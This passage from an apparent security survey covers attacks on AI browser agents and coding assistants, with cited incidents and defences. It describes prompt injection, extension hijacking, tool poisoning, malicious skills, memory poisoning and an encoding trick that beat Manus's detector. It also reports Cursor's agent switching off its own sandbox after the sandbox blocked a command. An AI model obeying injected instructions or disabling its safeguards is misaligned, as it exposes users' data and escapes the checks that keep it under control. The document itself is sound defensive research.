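For the second attack, Lee and colleagues recommend closing the storage to content scripts and having the background process send them only a short list of items, such as the user's colour theme. They also advise developers to keep sensitive work out of renderers. Sider, an extension with six million users, let its content scripts read the user's access key just to check whether a model was available, which the background process could have done itself.

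Their fourth recommendation, which addresses indirect prompt injection, is to keep page text from the part of the agent that makes the plan and to have a second model compare each proposed action with the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions. On 100 WebArena tasks, simple injections that tried to send the agent to another site succeeded 89% of the time against BrowserOS and 52% against Nanobrowser without these defences, and never succeeded with them. With them, BrowserOS completed 14% of its tasks instead of 20%, while Nanobrowser's rate hardly changed.

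The attacks in that test did not adapt to the checks, so the zeros are weak evidence that the checks would stop a persistent attacker. The second model also reads the agent's stated reason for each action, which an injection can influence. These checks would not stop a forged request, because the second model would treat the forgery as the user's instruction, and the agent's actions would match it.

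BrowserOS fixed the flaws that Lee and colleagues reported, but the other vendors had not replied when the paper was written. BrowserOS later changed its design so that the panel sends requests to a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues confirmed that a malicious web page could send requests to that server too. This attack was easier than the old one because the user only had to visit the page and the attacker didn't need a memory-corruption bug.

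### Commands from trusted websites

Checking the sender does not help much if the extension accepts too many senders. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes ShadowPrompt, a flaw disclosed in March 2026. Claude in Chrome accepted prompts from every subdomain of `claude.ai`, and one subdomain hosted another company's outdated CAPTCHA component, which had a cross-site scripting bug. Any website could load the component in an invisible frame, run a script there and send Claude a prompt as if the user had typed it. The attack required neither a click from the victim nor a compromised renderer.

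Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in version 1.0.41 of the extension. In May, researchers disclosed ClaudeBleed, which let another Chrome extension send commands to Claude, even one that had requested no permissions. Version 1.0.70 only partly fixed this, and researchers bypassed the fix within a day. Borah, who works for a company that sells security for AI agents, reported in September that both bugs were fixed.

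ClaudeBleed is particularly serious because it undermines Chrome's permission system. An extension with no permissions should be nearly harmless, but this flaw let it use an agent that could read and act in the user's accounts.

### BragJack: a malicious extension gives the orders

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a technique that worked against five products. The attacker must first get the victim to install a malicious extension, but the victim does not have to do anything after that. The extension needs permission to change web pages and redirect their network requests. Ordinary ad blockers have the same permissions, according to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*.

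Ankura (2026) describes the targets as having a "brain", the model on the vendor's website, and a "body", the privileged parts of the browser that carry out its commands. BragJack attacks the connection between them. The extension changes the vendor's page as it loads and adds its own code. The browser then accepts commands from that code because the page is on its list of trusted senders.

| Product | How the extension reached the agent | What it gained |
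|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | It weakened the protections of the built-in Gemini page and replaced one of the page's scripts | Local files, page contents, screenshots and possibly the camera and microphone |
| Perplexity Comet | It used a poorly protected test site from which the agent accepted commands | Local files, screenshots, browsing history and full control of the agent |
| Microsoft Edge | It inserted a prompt while Copilot was switching between its "Think" and "Do" modes | Control of the agent's actions |
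| Opera Neon | It used a variant of the same method | Emails and other data shown by the agent |
| Claude in Chrome | It used a marketing page that could pass prompts to Claude's side panel | Emails and other data shown by the agent |

Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that in the test on Comet, the agent opened the user's mailbox, summarised the five latest emails and sent the summary to another address. Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing". The attacker supplies the entire prompt, unlike in an indirect prompt injection, so training the model to distrust web pages would not stop the attack, and a classifier that scans pages would not detect it.

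How much BragJack adds to an attacker's power depends on the product. An extension that can change every page can already read an open mailbox and press its buttons, so in many cases the attacker could steal the same emails without the agent. The agent saves the attacker the work of writing code for each website. Access to local files is a bigger gain, because extensions do not normally have it. The vendors' rewards follow roughly the same order, with Google and Perplexity each paying $7,000, Microsoft $5,000, Opera $900 and Anthropic $600.

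Persuading people to install a malicious extension is not especially hard. In *AiFrame*, Zargarov traced 30 fake AI assistants for Chrome to a single operation with more than 260,000 users. The Chrome Web Store had featured several of them. Much of what the extensions did was controlled from the operator's server, so the operator could change their behavior after Google had reviewed the code. These extensions did not use BragJack, and Ankura knew of no real attack that did.

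Google fixed its flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft followed in early July. Ankura reports that all the vendors had issued patches by the time the research came out. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) adds that only the Chrome and Edge flaws have entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, so a company that relies on that register to learn of flaws in its software would miss the other three.

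### EMBRACE: relaxed rules in the browsers of coding assistants

Many coding assistants now include a small browser that the agent can use to preview a web app or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published EMBRACE, a study of these browsers in five products. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* lists three rules that ordinary browsers enforce: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. One of these rules failed in each product.

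The vendors had loosened restrictions in their browsers so that the AI could preview a local project or read a tab's contents. Help Net Security gives these reasons for the group as a whole, and the table matches them to products by type of flaw.

| Product | Rule that failed | Likely reason for relaxing it | Result | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A page cannot run commands | Letting the agent read a tab | The attacker's command ran on the developer's computer | Fixed on 1 October |
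| GitHub Copilot | Only the browser writes the address bar | Letting the agent read a tab | A fake sign-in page appeared under GitHub's address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Claude Desktop | A local file cannot read other files | Previewing local projects | One page could read any file on the computer | Fixed |
| VS Code | A local file cannot read other files | Previewing local projects | One page could read any file on the computer | Open |
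| OpenAI Codex | A local file cannot read other files | Previewing local projects | One page could read any file on the computer | Open |

The three file-reading attacks start with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up according to the project's instructions, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. The developer clicks the link and sees nothing unusual while the page searches the disk. On Forever Security's own machine, the page found and sent out passwords, access tokens for online services, and SSH keys, which programmers use to log in to other computers.

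Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to confine a local page to its project folder, but their check didn't cover background scripts that the page started. Codex had no such check.

File previews in programming tools had security flaws before agents used them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* reports that OX Security found similar flaws in preview extensions for VS Code. One of them, Live Server, has more than 72 million downloads. If it was running when a developer opened a malicious link, the attacker could copy files from the developer's computer. Agents increase the risk because they routinely open previews and give the developer links that look like the agent's own suggestions.

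Copilot relied on each page to report its own address and accepted any address in the right format, even a false one. The false address also appeared in the agent's list of open tabs. A defence that compares origins would fail if it took them from that list, because it would treat the attacker's page as GitHub.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so the study is also advertising. He still considers the technical details well documented. Fixes by two vendors also support the findings. GitHub fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever Security reported it, and Cursor issued a fix three weeks after receiving a report, though it never replied to the researchers.

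### Cursor's agent turns off its sandbox

Unlike the other attacks, the Cursor attack depends on the model. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with a single keypress.

Cursor ran commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit the damage they can do. The sandbox blocked this command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. In the test, the command only opened the calculator, but a real attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges.

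Help Net Security reports that the attack depends on the model and does not always work, but gives no success rate. Weizman says his company has seen agents bypass safeguards in other research too. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 has similarly worked around obstacles, so the Cursor case is probably not an anomaly.

A better model might have ignored the hidden command, or stopped when the sandbox blocked it. A more dependable fix is to let only the user turn the sandbox off, through a control the agent cannot operate. The agent then cannot remove the restriction, whatever the model decides to do.

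### Is trusting a project folder the user's decision?

Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever Security's reports, citing Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder before the tool works in it. On this view, a developer who clicks "Trust" has accepted what the project may do. OpenAI received a report on 27 July and had not responded by 29 October.

The vendors have a reasonable case, because setting up a project usually involves running its code, and that code can often read the files the developer can read. An attacker who has persuaded someone to trust and set up a malicious project may not need a flaw in the preview browser.

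But opening a page is a smaller step than running a program, and people can reasonably expect a browser to treat them differently. Claude Desktop and VS Code had a folder limit that applied to local pages, so their developers evidently meant to keep pages from reaching the rest of the disk. If a page can get around that limit, the product has failed, even if the user trusted the folder. Anthropic also handled the reports inconsistently. It declined the one that Forever Security filed on 23 July, then accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day.

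Weizman objects that the assistants are unusable in a folder the developer has not trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust". If he is right, the prompt records consent without giving the developer a real choice.

The same disagreement arose over GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. It involves symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Claude Code identified a file in its reasoning as a link to Claude's own settings, but asked the user only whether to edit a project file. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high severity and fixed it.

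Anthropic's argument is weaker here because the user consented only to the edit described in the prompt, and the software changed a different file. Current versions of Claude Code follow such links to the real file, so Anthropic changed the behaviour without accepting that it was a vulnerability.

### What a patch leaves in place

Borah separates bugs in the code from the authority an agent has while it works. A patch can stop a stranger from sending Claude a prompt, but Claude can still read the user's mail and act in the user's accounts, because that is what the product is for. The patch for ShadowPrompt stopped any website from using that flaw to command the agent, so Borah overstates his case when he says that two rounds of patches in 2026 brought "no reduction in exposure". But the next flaw of this kind will expose the same accounts, and three flaws in the channel to Claude in Chrome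 came to light between March and September.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether an attack would still work if the software identified every sender correctly and enforced every limit. BragJack would fail, but an email that persuades the agent to forward the user's messages would still work, because the agent is allowed to read and send email. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Zenity attributes its own attack on ChatGPT Atlas, which used a comment on X, to the product's design and not to traditional software bugs.

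Vendors can also reduce this authority, though the agent can then do less. At a security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed a malicious calendar invitation taking over a whole computer through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* explains that this worked because Comet could read and write local files, a weakness that Perplexity has since fixed. Zenity could not reach local files through Gemini in Chrome, but it did get Gemini to delete servers in the user's Amazon cloud account.

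## What do connected tools and stored memory add to the risk?

Connected tools can turn a successful injection into stolen data, and stored memory can let a single injection act again in later sessions. An agent that can read the user's email and send messages has private data to leak, unlike one that only reads public web pages. Tools and add-on packages also add their own text to the model's input. Researchers have confirmed hundreds of malicious packages for agents, but there is much less evidence of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. In one study, current coding agents rarely saved an injected instruction to their memory files.

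### Three powers that leak data together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that an attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An email tool can provide all three. In his example, a stranger emails the user's assistant, claims the user wants password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address, and asks the assistant to delete them from the inbox afterwards.

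Suppose the assistant obeys such messages every time. Removing any one of the powers would still prevent the theft:

| Power removed | What the assistant does instead | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Works only with text the user wrote | The stranger's message never reaches the model |
| Private data | Works in a new, empty mailbox | The assistant obeys but finds no reset emails to forward |
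| External communication | Reads and summarises mail but can send nothing out | The model reads the reset emails, but the attacker never receives them |

Each removal also makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that never sees strangers' messages cannot answer them. No single removal makes the assistant harmless, either. In the last row, the stranger could still have the reset emails deleted, because that requires only a delete function and a model that follows the stranger's instructions. The trifecta is a test for data theft and does not cover other harmful actions.

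External communication is especially hard to remove because many ordinary functions send data. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on Superhuman's email assistant in which the user had asked only for a summary of recent mail. An injection in one email made the assistant submit material from dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. The assistant was allowed to display images from `docs.google.com`, the domain that Google Forms also uses. Google Forms saves data included in the address of a request, so loading an "image" from that domain could send the stolen text to the attacker. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

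Willison reports in *The Summer of Johann* that ChatGPT had a similar gap in August 2025. Its list of safe image addresses included a Microsoft cloud-storage domain where anyone can rent space and read the access logs, so an attacker could steal a user's chat history and stored memories.

A browser agent that works in the user's signed-in browser has all three powers from the start. Other agents gain them as users connect tools. GitHub's connector alone gave agents all three, because it could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually closed the sending route soon after this kind of flaw was reported, but Willison points out that no vendor can do this when the user has combined tools from several suppliers. Many people have already given agents some of this access. A 2026 report by the security company Menlo found that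 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 33% to their browsers and 20% to financial accounts.

### Code that runs before the warning

A tool that runs code adds another risk, because an agent may execute an attacker's program while trying to read it. Salt Labs, a security research team, demonstrated this on Manus, a general-purpose agent, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (2 October 2026).

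Researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden prompt to a Gmail account connected to Manus. The agent flagged the prompt to the user as malicious, but Salt Labs concluded that Manus had already started to follow the instructions when a security mechanism interrupted it. The researchers therefore looked for a form of text that the mechanism would detect too late.

After trying Base64, a common encoding, they succeeded with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript using only a few punctuation marks. The email now contained what looked like gibberish, and Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode it. It warned the user only after the code had run.

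A late warning may help the user limit the damage, but it cannot recover data a program has already sent. The test by Salt Labs used a simple, harmless statement, so it does not show how much an attacker could have reached from that server. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. Better recognition of JSFuck would stop only this trick. A more general fix would be to check the code tool's input before it runs, or to run unfamiliar code in a sandbox with no private data and no network connection.

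An earlier weakness in Manus shows how two tools together can defeat a protection that holds against either alone. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* explains that an injection could call a tool that opened a port on Manus's machine to the internet without anyone's confirmation. The machine also ran a browser-based code editor. A password protected the editor, but Manus stored it in a file on the same machine. An agent that could both read the file and open the port could therefore give an attacker the editor's address and password.

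### How a tool's description reaches the model

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's supplier runs a program called a server, and the user's scaffold connects to it as a client. Anthropic introduced the protocol in late 2024. By August 2026, its public registry listed 21,643 servers, as Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found in a survey of the whole registry. A connection works like this:

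1. The server sends the client a list of its tools, each with a description in ordinary language.
2. The client puts these descriptions into the model's input.
3. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and adds the reply to the interaction history.

The server can therefore influence the model before the model calls any tool. In a tool poisoning attack, a tool's description contains instructions for the model. For example, a weather tool's description might state that the model must first read a file of passwords and include its contents in the request. The model receives the descriptions from all connected servers in one input, so the weather server's text can also change how the model uses another server's email tool. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), attackers can hide such text from human reviewers with invisible characters. They can also write descriptions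 that make a model prefer their tool to a trusted one.

An attacker who poisons a tool's description has to design the text for that position. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first revealing how serious tool poisoning could be, notes that existing injections become much less successful when an attacker moves them from a tool's replies to its description.

Two measurements of how common tool poisoning is differ widely. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for typical poisoning phrases and found none, which gives an upper limit of 0.027% at 95% confidence. That limit is somewhat too low, because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Based on those 4,238 repositories, the limit is about 0.09%. The scanner would also have missed disguised wording.

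In contrast, *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists tool-poisoning findings for 47 of 414 live servers, or 11%. It tested servers that anyone could reach over the internet, so it covered a different group and could observe what they sent. But automated findings are often wrong. When Kraishan manually checked a sample of his own scanner's findings for seven other kinds of flaw, only 56% were correct. Neither study establishes how many servers deliberately attack their users, though the first suggests that crude attacks are rare in the official registry.

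### Tools that change after approval

A user may approve a server whose descriptions are harmless, and its owner may later replace them with harmful ones. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCPThreatHive* explains that MCP has no way to tie an approval to one version of a description, so a past audit may no longer apply.

Kraishan compared successive registry entries for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one change that left every identifier the same. Many of these changes were probably new wording, since 36.4% of the servers had edited their descriptions. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but a client that has already installed a server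 receives no notice when it moves.

These figures do not measure changes to tool descriptions, because the registry does not store them. Kraishan recommends that it start doing so, and that clients require fresh consent when a server moves to a new host. Clients could also pin the tool descriptions a user has approved. The scaffold would save a short fingerprint of each description (a cryptographic hash), check it at each connection and ask the user to approve the description again if it had changed. Servers change often enough that users would soon tire of these requests, so the client would need to show exactly what had changed.

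In a case from December 2026, the new instructions arrived in a tool's replies, so pinned descriptions would not have helped. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a developer had been using the Chinese company's official command-line tool through an agent for about an hour when many of his requests began to fail. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text addressed to the agent, with a request for the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

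The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, which made a tampered copy of the tool unlikely. The company then confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such measures as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but a single request later produced the same reply. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had handed over the data. The case still shows that text sent by a reputable supplier over a genuine connection can contain instructions that do not serve the user.

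### Malicious skill packages

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. A malicious skill has an advantage over a malicious web page because the user installed it for the agent to follow. It can also make an attack look like part of the task. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gives the examples of presenting password access as "authentication setup" and file collection as "context synchronization".

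The best-documented campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted ClawHub, the main marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. By 5 February 2026, a second security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings to rank higher in the listings. The skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for AI services.

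Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, so the attackers could publish in bulk with very little effort.

The largest later count suggests that malicious skills had become a small share of the marketplace. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined all 66,157 skills on ClawHub on 20 April 2026. Its automated analysis flagged 2,473, and the researchers confirmed 627 of those as malicious after running them and reviewing the evidence by hand. That is 0.9% of the total, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit, although the two used different methods. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 remained on the registry, all with a warning label.

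None of these counts is complete. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, but that number counts republished copies separately and leaves out flagged skills that there was no time to review. More importantly, the share of skills that are malicious is a poor guide to how many people installed one, especially when attackers inflate the rankings.

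One proposed remedy is for publishers to sign their skills digitally, so that the scaffold can check who released a skill and whether anyone has altered it since. This would prevent an attacker from altering a trusted publisher's skill undetected, but the twelve ClawHavoc accounts could have signed their own skills. Signatures would have made that campaign harder only if the marketplace had also verified its publishers' identities, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that no marketplace did. Users would still depend on someone having reviewed a signed skill's contents.

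### An injection that outlasts the session

Some malicious skills also write to the agent's memory, so their instructions remain after the skill finishes. A memory attack works much like persistent cross-site scripting, because the scaffold stores an attacker's text and loads it into later sessions. Each later session gives the attacker another chance, even if the user no longer has the original page or email open.

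*MemHarmBench* (2026) separates such an attack into three stages: the agent encounters the instruction, the memory retains it, and the agent later acts on it. When a scaffold fetches only the relevant notes from a large store, the attacker must also get it to fetch the note containing the instruction. *InjecMEM* (2026) does this with text designed to match later requests, followed by a command optimized to work amid other material. A single interaction was enough to steer later answers, although the tests used harmless outputs.

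An attacker can plant instructions in stored memory without persuading the model to save them. In October 2025, LayerX reported a flaw in ChatGPT Atlas that let a malicious page write instructions into ChatGPT's memory by cross-site request forgery. The instructions could then affect a later, unrelated chat. The flaw was in how the service checked requests, so training the model to resist injections would not have fixed it.

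Cisco demonstrated another way to bypass the model in Claude Code. A malicious software package changed the agent's global memory file and a setting that runs each time the user submits a prompt. The changes affected every project and survived restarts. Anthropic blocked this method in version 2.1.50.

Stored memory also gives attackers more to steal through an injection. Starting each task with an empty history would have stopped the attacks by Wang and colleagues, but it gives less protection if the agent then loads personal details from memory.

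### How four models treated poisoned memory files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested the final stage, in which the agent acts on what its memory contains. The University of Washington researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with files of instructions, preferences and notes for the agent to read and update. They ran two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex, and planted one of three rules:

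- The main instruction file required new Python files to include code that read the user's private SSH key and printed it. The rule presented this as a licence audit.
- A file of coding preferences called for an old version of a software package with known security flaws.
- A file on general behaviour required the agent to recommend an American Express card in reply to any question about money.

The user then asked for something ordinary, such as a new search algorithm or advice on everyday spending. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent followed the rule in ten single sessions. The last column shows how often the rule was still in the files at the end of separate three-session runs, averaged over the three rules.

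| Model | Wrote the key-reading code | Installed the flawed package | Recommended the card | Rule still in the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

The stronger models refused the openly dangerous rule but mostly followed the one that looked like a normal project requirement. The samples are so small that even zero successes in ten sessions are compatible with a true rate of about 26%. Each rule also had its own file, so a difference between columns may come from the file rather than the goal.

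GPT-5.2 accepted the rule, copied it into the main instruction file and told the user to install the package, so its zero for the package does not reflect caution. Copying the rule there made it more prominent in later sessions than the attacker had made it.

Opus 4.7 identified the credit-card rule as a probable injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking is reasonable when an agent is editing someone else's files, but the rule usually stayed. If the user then switched to a cheaper model, perhaps after reaching a usage limit, that model could follow the rule. The GPT models more often deleted the key-reading rule and wrote a security rule in its place.

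Earlier sessions could also make an attack more or less effective. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the key-reading test, Haiku's rate rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last, apparently because the model found the same code in a file it had already written. Opus and GPT-5.5 installed the flawed package in most sessions when there had been no earlier attack, but never did so if they had encountered the key-reading rule first. Recognising one attack may have made them more suspicious of the next.

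The most reassuring result is that, in early trials, the researchers could not readily get the agents to write malicious text from outside sources into their memory files, so they planted the rules themselves for these tests. A real attacker might instead publish a useful-looking instruction file and wait for people to copy it, since programmers often share such files online.

### Review before saving, and separate memories

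Gadgil and colleagues recommend that scaffolds require explicit review before anyone changes an important memory file, and that scaffolds check these files again at the start of each session. The review would give the user a chance to notice when an agent adds a strange rule. It would help less when someone pastes in a long file from a forum, because that person has already decided to trust it. The check at the start of the session could still find a strange rule in that file, but like any other injection detector, it would have difficulty telling an attack from a user's preference.

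They also suggest dividing memory into levels of trust, so that a file of notes can supply facts but cannot override safety rules. Keeping a separate memory for each project would limit the damage further, because a poisoned entry could not affect other projects as it did in Cisco's attack. The flawed package would be the hardest case for this design, because the rule was in a file of coding preferences, where a version number belongs, and did not ask the agent to break any safety rule. To catch it, the scaffold would have to check the package against a list of known vulnerabilities before installing it.

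## What can the scaffold enforce when the model has been deceived?

A scaffold can limit what a deceived model does by using ordinary code to control which data the model receives and which of its actions run. In an October 2026 study, an experimental browser agent called SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks, even though the researchers assumed that injected instructions would always deceive the model. That result depended on websites labelling their own content and on a simulated user refusing every request an attacker had influenced. Chrome's agent has looser limits that need no help from websites. Neither design can check whether the information on a page is true.

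### Isolation and least privilege

Training and classifiers make an injection less likely to take control of the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses "containment" for the other half of the problem, which is what tools, data and credentials the agent can reach after an injection succeeds. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

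The scaffold can run the agent in a separate browser profile, with its own cookies, logins and history. If a train-booking agent's profile is signed in only to the ticket site, an injection cannot make the agent read the user's mail. This would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, which relied on the user's open Gmail session. But the agent also couldn't email the ticket to a friend.

A restricted network lets the agent contact only approved hosts. This stops the agent from posting data directly to an attacker's server, but data can still leave through an approved service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injection that makes an agent with permission to send email send stolen data in a plausible message. Trail of Bits similarly got data out through a Google search.

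The scaffold can also keep credentials out of the model's input. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the model has no direct access to stored passwords and that the user must confirm before the browser signs in with one. An injection can't make the model repeat a password it never received. But once the browser has signed in, the agent can use the account without the password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

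### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a rule for designing agents. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It processes untrusted input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

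An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as with a person approving its actions. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, because property C also covers purchases and deletions.

Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each pair of properties. A web research assistant processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C), so it runs in a sandboxed browser without saved logins. A coding agent has access to sensitive company systems (B) and also has C, so the scaffold filters what it reads by author. A travel assistant has A and B, so it asks before every booking or payment. It also opens only web addresses from trusted sources, because an address composed by the model could contain private data.

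The train-booking agent needs all three, because it must read pages that may include strangers' text, use an account with a saved card, and make a payment. For this agent, the rule means in practice that it asks the user before paying.

Agents that follow the rule can still do harm. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available, but later added that an agent combining untrusted input with the ability to change things can cause damage even without private data. Meta agreed and changed a diagram that had labelled pairs like this as safe. An agent with only untrusted input and access to private data can still give its user a false answer, which was the easiest goal for the attacker in tests by Chen and colleagues. Meta says the rule does not cover such lower-consequence results.

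The limit applies only within a session. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, in which the agent may have a different pair of properties. But if the scaffold loads stored memory into that window, the memory may include text from an untrusted page, which would give the agent property A before it opens anything.

Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. For example, it can research a question on the open web and then consult internal systems, provided the scaffold first permanently cuts off its outside communication. An injection from the web is still in the history and may distort the agent's work, but the agent cannot send the internal data to the attacker.

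### CaMeL: the plan comes before the untrusted data

The Rule of Two applies to the agent's powers as a whole. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which instead tracks individual pieces of data. An agent using CaMeL can therefore have all three properties, as long as the scaffold controls which data reaches which action.

The design extends one that Willison proposed in 2023, with two models. The privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks, "Find my booking reference in the last email from Maya's travel agent, and send it to the address for Maya in the same email." The privileged model would write a program along these lines:

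```
message   = get_last_email(sender="travel agent")
reference = ask_quarantined("Find the booking reference", message)
address   = ask_quarantined("Find Maya's address", message, type=Email)
send_email(to=address, body=reference)
```

CaMeL then handles the request like this:

1. The privileged model writes the program, in a restricted form of Python, from the user's request alone. It has not seen the email.
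2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email in `message` and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the reference and the address. The interpreter accepts the address only if it has the form of an email address.
4. Both results inherit the email's label, because they were derived from it. Labels can also record who may read a value.
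5. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy allows messages only to known contacts and this address is new, CaMeL asks the user.

An injection in the email cannot add a step, because the program was complete before either model read the email. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Maya's. CaMeL's label check catches this substitution, but Willison's own design would have missed it, as he acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

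Separating the two models also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never receives the email, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use tools, but they do not claim to have solved prompt injection itself. Somebody has to write and maintain the security policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start accepting all of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a smaller language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

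CaMeL loses the most usefulness on tasks where the next step depends on something the agent has to read first. This loss is partly deliberate. A paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes designs that gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Why browsing is harder to plan

Sending an email takes the same tool call every time, but a ticket site may show a cookie notice, a seat map or a message that the train is full. The agent often can't tell which button to press until the page has loaded. *Twin Agent* (2026) writes an undefended agent's choice of action as

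$$A_t = \pi(T, U, I_t)$$

where $T$ is trusted information such as the user's task, $U$ is untrusted content such as a web page, and $I_t$ is the interaction history. CaMeL's planner works without $U$. A browser agent can't simply do the same, because the page contains the options it must choose from. The history is also a problem, since it may contain reasoning that an earlier page influenced. *Twin Agent* proposes a compromise in which one agent explores the untrusted content and passes short, bounded hints to another, which carries out the privileged actions.

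*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full separation. Its planner writes one long plan in advance, with branches for what the agent may find. For the train, the plan might include closing a cookie notice if there is one and signing in if the site requires it. The planner never sees the screen, so a separate model looks at it and reports which condition is true.

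An injection cannot add an action to this plan, but an attacker can influence which branch the agent takes. A fake button or a hidden element may cause the model that reads the screen to misjudge which condition is true. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a fake sign-in box could send the agent to the branch where it enters the user's password.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which controls the agent's web requests and MCP tool calls. If a site has an approved map of its operations, COBRA can permit one operation and block another on the same site, which a list of permitted hosts cannot do. COBRA cannot yet check what free text means or whether a valid request has a hidden effect. An agent that plans without seeing the page also has no dependable way to recover when something unexpected appears.

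### SPIDES: hiding the parts of a page that could do harm

SPIDES, by Zverev and colleagues, lets the main model plan while it reads the page, but replaces risky parts of the text with placeholders. In its threat model, the user, the browser, the scaffold and the model's provider are trusted. The attacker may run a website, post text on a trusted site, or control an advertisement in a frame. The user keeps a list of trusted sites and is assumed to have accounts only on those.

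The operators of trusted sites add two labels to elements in the page's code. The integrity label shows whether the operator vouches for the content, and the reader label lists who may receive it. On the ticket site, the labels could look like this:

| Element | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the model receives at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "08:02 to London, £34" | Trusted | Everyone | The full text |
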